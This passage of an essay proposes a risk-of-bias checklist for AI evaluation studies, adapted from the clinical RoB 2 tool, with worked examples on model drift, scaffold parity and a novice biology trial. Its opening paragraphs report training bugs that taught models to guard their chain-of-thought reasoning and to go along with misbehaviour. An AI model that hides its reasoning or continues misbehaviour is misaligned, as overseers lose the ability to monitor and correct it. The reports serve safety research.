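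Fixing the bug may not be enough to protect later models. Both companies have trained some models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model can learn guarded reasoning from those outputs even if its own rewards never depend on the chain of thought. To test this, a developer would also have to exclude the earlier models' outputs from the training data.

Anthropic removed more of the uncertainty after a different bug in the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to passages thezvi quotes, one dataset was meant to teach the model to report its own bad behaviour, but the bug also trained it to behave badly. Anthropic found that the early model was about twice as likely to go along with misbehaviour already written into its turn as Mythos Preview had been at a similar stage. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the dataset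 was used, so the final models did not go through the faulty training.

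## Questions for judging the risk of bias in a study

Readers can rarely rerun a study, so they must judge from the published details whether a deviation could have produced the result. Reviewers of clinical trials do this by answering fixed questions. The seven questions below adapt RoB 2's questions about deviations from intended interventions to AI studies. They are a new proposal, and nobody has tested whether two assessors would give the same answers.

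An assessor judges each result separately. They first write down the claim that the result supports, because the claim determines what counts as a deviation, and then apply the questions.

| Topic | Question | Evidence that helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Did the researchers identify what they tested? | Snapshot name or hash of the weights, provider, settings, harness and scaffold versions |
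| Match | Did every arm receive the intervention that the claim describes? | Saved prompts and replies, a reproduced score, unit tests of training code |
| Stability | Did the tested system stay the same during data collection? | Dates of requests, repeated checks, weights on the researchers' own hardware |
| Parity | Were the arms alike in everything except the thing under comparison? | Scaffold, provider, test period, limits and tuning effort for each arm |
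| Completeness | Did the analysis include every planned run, in its original arm? | Counts of failed, dropped and repeated runs, and the rule for scoring failures |
| Consequence | Could a deviation or gap have changed the conclusion? | A plausible mechanism and a rough estimate of its size |
| Remedy | Did the researchers correct the problem or show that the conclusion holds anyway? | Reruns, rescored replies, worst-case calculations |

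A "yes" is reassuring for every topic except consequence. An assessor judging a single benchmark score skips parity, because there is no second arm.

### From answers to a judgement

The possible answers are the same as in RoB 2, except that "not reported" replaces "no information". "Probably yes" counts as "yes" and "probably no" as "no". The answers lead to a judgement as follows:

- The risk is low if the first five answers are all "yes", or if the answer on consequence is "no".
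- The risk is high if the answer on match, stability, parity or completeness is "no", the answer on consequence is "yes", and the researchers did not remedy the problem.
- Any other combination gives some concerns.

A "no" on the identity question is not enough for a high risk-of-bias rating, because a vague description is not a deviation. But without a precise description, the assessor often can't answer the questions on match and stability.

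The consequence question is about the conclusion because almost every study departs from its plan in some harmless way. Sterne and colleagues similarly tell users of RoB 2 to raise concerns only about problems likely to affect the result notably. A typing error in a prompt that lowers both models' scores by a tenth of a point is irrelevant to a 20-point gap between them.

According to Higgins and colleagues, the meaning of "no information" in RoB 2 depends on the question. If the question is about evidence of a problem, "no information" means that there is no such evidence, but if it is about something researchers normally report, such as whether they lost track of any participants, missing information is a reason for concern. Model versions, dates and failed calls are easy to report, so "not reported" on any of the first five topics leads to a rating of "some concerns" unless the gap could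 not have changed the conclusion. If no remedy is reported, the answer is "no", since researchers who have fixed a problem usually mention it.

Assessors should not use "not reported" when the circumstances make an answer likely. Higgins and colleagues would accept "probably yes" for an undescribed randomisation procedure in a large trial run by an experienced unit. Similarly, if a team sent every request to a dated snapshot in one afternoon, the system probably stayed the same, even if the paper doesn't discuss updates.

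Under this rule, a team that admits to an uncorrected fault may be rated at high risk of bias, while a team that hides the same fault is rated only as having some concerns. Assessors can reduce the advantage of hiding faults by checking public changelogs and asking the researchers for the missing details, as Sterne and colleagues recommend for trials. They should also state whether a rating of some concerns comes from a known deviation or missing information.

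### Three studies

The table applies the questions to two invented studies and one real trial. The trial appears twice because it could support two different claims.

| Topic | Prompts tested weeks apart | Models in different scaffolds | Trial: offering access | Trial: skilled use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Yes | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Match | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
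| Parity | No | No | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consequence | Yes | Yes | Probably no | Yes |
| Remedy | No | No | Not needed | No |
| Judgement | High | High | Low | High |

### Prompts tested weeks apart

Suppose a team tests an old prompt on Google's gemini-3.7-flash in the last week of September 2026 and a new prompt in the middle of October, using the same model name both times. The new prompt scores 3 points higher. But according to Google's changelog of 8 October, cited in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash. The switch isn't visible in the model's replies, so the team could easily miss it.

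An assessor can work out from the dates in the paper which model answered each prompt. The new prompt ran on the wrong model, and an update that changed the score by 3 points could explain the entire result. The assessor can't predict the direction of the bias, because a newer model may do better or worse on a particular test. RoB 2 advises assessors not to guess in such cases.

The assessor could rate the comparison as low risk if the team had interleaved the two prompts and the difference between their results had been similar before and after 8 October.

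A changelog with no relevant entry is weak evidence that a model stayed the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* repeated its audits of several providers' models after five weeks. Its results were consistent with model versions having changed under the same names, but no provider document reported such a change in that period. Unless the study team ran its own checks, the answer on stability is "not reported" and the result is rated "some concerns".

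### Models in different scaffolds

Suppose a company reports that its model solved 58% of 500 coding tasks in the company's own scaffold, while a rival's model solved 51% in a public one. The company names every version, runs both models over one weekend and counts every timeout as a failure.

In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) designed a risk-of-bias instrument for machine-learning studies. Two of its questions help to show what differs between a study's arms. The first is whether the arms have equal access to task-relevant information. A scaffold with a better search tool, or one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning, gives its model more information. The second is whether the researchers matched, or at least reported, the arms' budgets for computation, data and model size. In an agent study, these budgets should include the limits on turns and tokens.

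The 7-point lead is smaller than the 9.5-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5's scores in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro. The choice of scaffold could therefore explain the whole lead, and it probably favours the company, which has more reason to tune its scaffold for its own model. The result is at high risk of bias as evidence that the company's model is better. But the risk is low for a customer choosing between these two complete systems, because the answer to the parity question is then "yes".

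The company could remedy the problem by running both models in both scaffolds. It might find:

| Model | Company's scaffold | Public scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Company's model | 58% | 52% |
| Rival's model | 55% | 51% |

The company's model now leads by 3 points in one scaffold and 1 point in the other. The other 4 points of the original lead came from testing the rival in a scaffold where it does worse. With 500 tasks and a standard error of about 3 points, neither of the smaller leads is clearly different from zero.

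### A trial of help for laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, and worked on laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

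The main outcome was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The paper identifies the models by family, including Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3. It does not give snapshot names or sampling settings. A claim about any one model would need those details, but the intervention was access to the current frontier models of three companies. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the result may not apply to the versions the public used.

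Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so they had GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 for the last five. These additions fit the trial's definition of the intervention, so they do not count as deviations. One figure caption dates GPT-5's arrival to week 5, but 7 August was in week 7. Anthropic's routing bug also began during the trial but affected few requests before the trial ended.

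Total use of the models per person ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. The average was 23 prompts a day. Two of the 77 people withdrew within 48 hours without opening the tools. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the group never uploaded an image, but their count excludes Claude, whose data could not be exported with files, so the true share may be lower.

Four people in the internet group reported using AI despite the rules, two of them once and two occasionally. Another seven gave no answer. Under RoB 2, this use would count as a deviation if people sought out AI because the trial had denied it to them. Hong and colleagues found that excluding the four did not change any conclusion.

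A worst-case calculation also suggests that AI use in the internet group does not explain the lack of a significant benefit. If all four of these people were among the five who completed the core tasks, excluding them would leave 4 of 77 against 1 of 72, with a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.20. If the seven people who gave no answer were also excluded, and all five completers were among those eleven, the comparison would be 4 of 77 against 0 of 65, with a *p*-value of about 0.08. This second case is very unlikely, because those seven had withdrawn from the study or lost contact with it.

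Hong and colleagues kept all 153 people in their assigned groups for the main analysis. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. The result is at low risk of bias from deviations as an estimate of the effect of offering novices access to these models.

The trial gives much weaker evidence about how well the models would help a novice who used them skilfully. Hong and colleagues also report a per-protocol analysis of the 128 people who met the trial's attendance and engagement criteria. But a single web search counted as engagement, so the criteria measured attendance much more than use of the models.

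The per-protocol analysis made little difference to the main outcome, but it changed the result for cell culture:

| Analysis | Model group | Internet group | Difference | One-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Per-protocol | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

The per-protocol analysis dropped 21 people who had failed the task and four who had succeeded. People who kept attending may have been more capable or more motivated than those who left, and the reasons for leaving may have differed between the groups. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several secondary outcomes. The significant result is therefore weaker evidence than its *p*-value suggests.

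Hong and colleagues also examined whether success was related to how much people used the models. In the model group, greater token use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success in cell culture (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). They take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, but the interval is too wide to rule one out. People who were struggling may also have asked the models more questions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve.

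A study with a low risk of bias can still give an imprecise result. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

RoB 2 would cover some other features of the trial under outcome measurement and selection of the reported result. For example, after the sessions ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one group. The lower threshold may still have raised the success rates in both.

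### Whether clinical tools suit AI studies

Rezaee argues that clinical instruments presuppose a treatment-effect design and do not transfer to comparisons between learning systems. His examples are Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool and ROBIS, which reviewers use to assess systematic reviews. For his own review of whether language models can replace specialised machine-learning models, he therefore built a six-domain instrument called SRB-6 and applied it to 43 studies:

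| Domain | Question, in substance | Low | High | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline adequacy | Is there a well-tuned specialised baseline? | 21 | 6 | 16 |
| Information parity | Do the arms have equal access to relevant information? | 12 | 4 | 27 |
| Budget parity | Did the researchers match or report the budgets? | 4 | 2 | 37 |
| Contamination control | Did they check for test questions in the training data? | 4 | 1 | 38 |
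| Construct validity | Does the metric test the property claimed? | 15 | 4 | 24 |
| Evaluative independence | Did anyone other than the method's developers test it? | 26 | 17 | 0 |

Of the 258 ratings, 142 (55%) were "unclear". Rezaee explains that this reflects what the studies reported and does not show that they were biased. He made all the ratings himself, so nobody knows how closely a second assessor would have agreed.

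His objection is weak for controlled comparisons. If a team trains the same starting model with two methods, or runs the same model with two prompts, it is estimating the effect of an intervention. As in a trial, the arms may receive different treatment, and the analysis may leave out failed runs. Rezaee's questions about information and budgets also address unequal treatment of the arms. Only three of his 43 studies were rated low risk in at least four domains and high risk in none. All three were ablations, which remove part of a system to measure its effect, or independent re-analyses.

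A comparison of two finished models is less like a trial, because the models may differ in size, training data and training method at once. Assessing deviations can still show whether the researchers tested both models fairly, but not which of these factors caused a difference in scores.

Rezaee's objection is strongest for a single benchmark score, because without a comparison there is no treatment effect. The score is a measurement, and its bias is the difference between the published score and the one a correct run would have produced. The questions on identity, match, stability and completeness still apply, but faults cannot cancel out between arms.

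SRB-6 and the seven questions cover different problems. A study could do well in all six of Rezaee's domains even if the provider changed the model halfway through. It could also be rated low risk on the seven questions even if its test questions were in the model's training data. Anyone judging a study as a whole needs to consider both.

Sterne and colleagues left funding source out of the RoB 2 risk-of-bias tool because they expected it to cause bias only through problems the tool already covers. By the same reasoning, an evaluation by a method's developers is not automatically biased, but assessors should look closely at whether the developers tuned the baseline as carefully as their own method.

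Risk-of-bias tools are hard to apply consistently. Sterne and colleagues report that users of Cochrane's original tool found some domains confusing, often rated trials as unclear, and agreed only moderately with one another. RoB 2's signalling questions and algorithms were meant to help, but they take time. Higgins and colleagues say reviewers are unlikely to be able to assess every result in every trial.

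For AI studies, the consequence question will probably cause the most disagreement, because it requires estimating how much a fault could matter. Two people should answer the questions independently, write down their reasons and compare their answers. They can save time by assessing only the results they plan to rely on.

### What researchers should report

Assessors could answer most of the questions from the following records:

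| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Versions | Snapshot name or weight hash, provider, any aggregator, and the inference engine if the researchers ran the model |
| Dates | Start and end of each arm, and a time for every request |
| Prompts and settings | Full system and user prompts, tool descriptions, chat template, temperature, reasoning effort and output limit |
| Code | The exact commit (a saved version of the code) for the harness, scaffold or training program, with library versions |
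| Raw outputs | Every reply before answer extraction, with its length and the reason it ended |
| Failed calls | Number and type of errors in each arm, retries, and how the researchers scored failures |
| Deviations | What went wrong, which runs it affected, and what the researchers repeated or excluded |

*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, advises developers to request an immutable model version and record it with each run. Researchers should do this too, but they should also record access dates, because other parts of the serving stack can change while the model version stays the same. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), a paper on agents, the records for hosted Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models include the model identifiers, decoding settings and access dates.

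Most of these records are easy to keep because software can save them automatically, but publishing them can be harder. Raw outputs may contain personal information, and full prompts can reveal private test questions that would then end up in training data. In such cases, researchers could publish the settings and error counts and give trusted reviewers access to the rest.

Hong and colleagues published their analysis code, their pre-registration material and a statistical analysis plan registered before they learned who was in which group. Readers can use these records to trace the changes to the statistical test and success thresholds. Snapshot names and daily records of the available models would have let readers trace the intervention just as easily.

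### The drift-audit proposal

Good records describe the system at the time of the study, but they don't show whether it still behaves the same way. *Position*, a paper for ICML 2026, argues that the conference should require a "drift-audit artifact" when a paper's main claims depend materially on models accessed through a provider's API. The artifact would have three parts:

- A small set of probes would test properties that ought to stay constant, such as the format of a reply, the form of a tool call, or whether the model refuses a particular request.
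- Provenance metadata, in a form that software can read, would record the source and configuration of the tested model.
- A rerun script would let other people check for changes after publication.

The paper also calls for providers to version their models' behaviour and publish machine-readable changelogs. It predicts that this would make replications more stable and help researchers find out sooner why a result no longer reproduced.

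The probes should cost little to run. Sending 25 probes 20 times each, with 300 tokens per reply, would use 150,000 output tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that is $1.50 plus the cost of the input. Rerunning an entire agent benchmark would cost far more. Most of the expense of the probes would be in writing them, maintaining the script and reviewing the artifact, which could be a burden for a small team.

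Deciding what counts as a change is harder. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes similar checks for companies that use hosted models, lists several unsolved problems, including how to choose tests, account for random variation in replies, set alarm thresholds, identify the cause of a change and limit the cost of computation. If a conference required an artifact without setting standards on these points, it could receive many scripts that raise constant false alarms or detect almost nothing.

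Probes for model drift should include some of the study's own tasks, because a model can pass format checks while its accuracy falls. In an exploratory test, *Test Before You Deploy* found that an overall score can hide losses in individual risk categories, so researchers should also report results by category.

Checks after publication also cannot show whether the model changed during the study. If a provider updated the model between two arms and did not change it again, every later run of the probes would match the results recorded at the end of the study. Only probes run during data collection can help answer the stability question.

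A rerun script is useful only while the provider still serves the model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that four in five migrations from retired models in open-source applications came after the old model had stopped responding. Shorter notice from providers made late migrations more common, and the failures were often quiet. A research script that nobody maintains is likely to break in the same way. If the provider redirects the old name, as Google did with gemini-3.7-flash, the script may keep running but test a different model.

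ICML could reasonably require the metadata now, since they take little effort to report and remain useful after the model is no longer available. It should also ask for probe results from the period of the study, but only after testing the probes and alarm thresholds on a sample of papers. A rerun script should be optional and cannot replace the raw outputs, which readers can still rescore after the provider retires the model.
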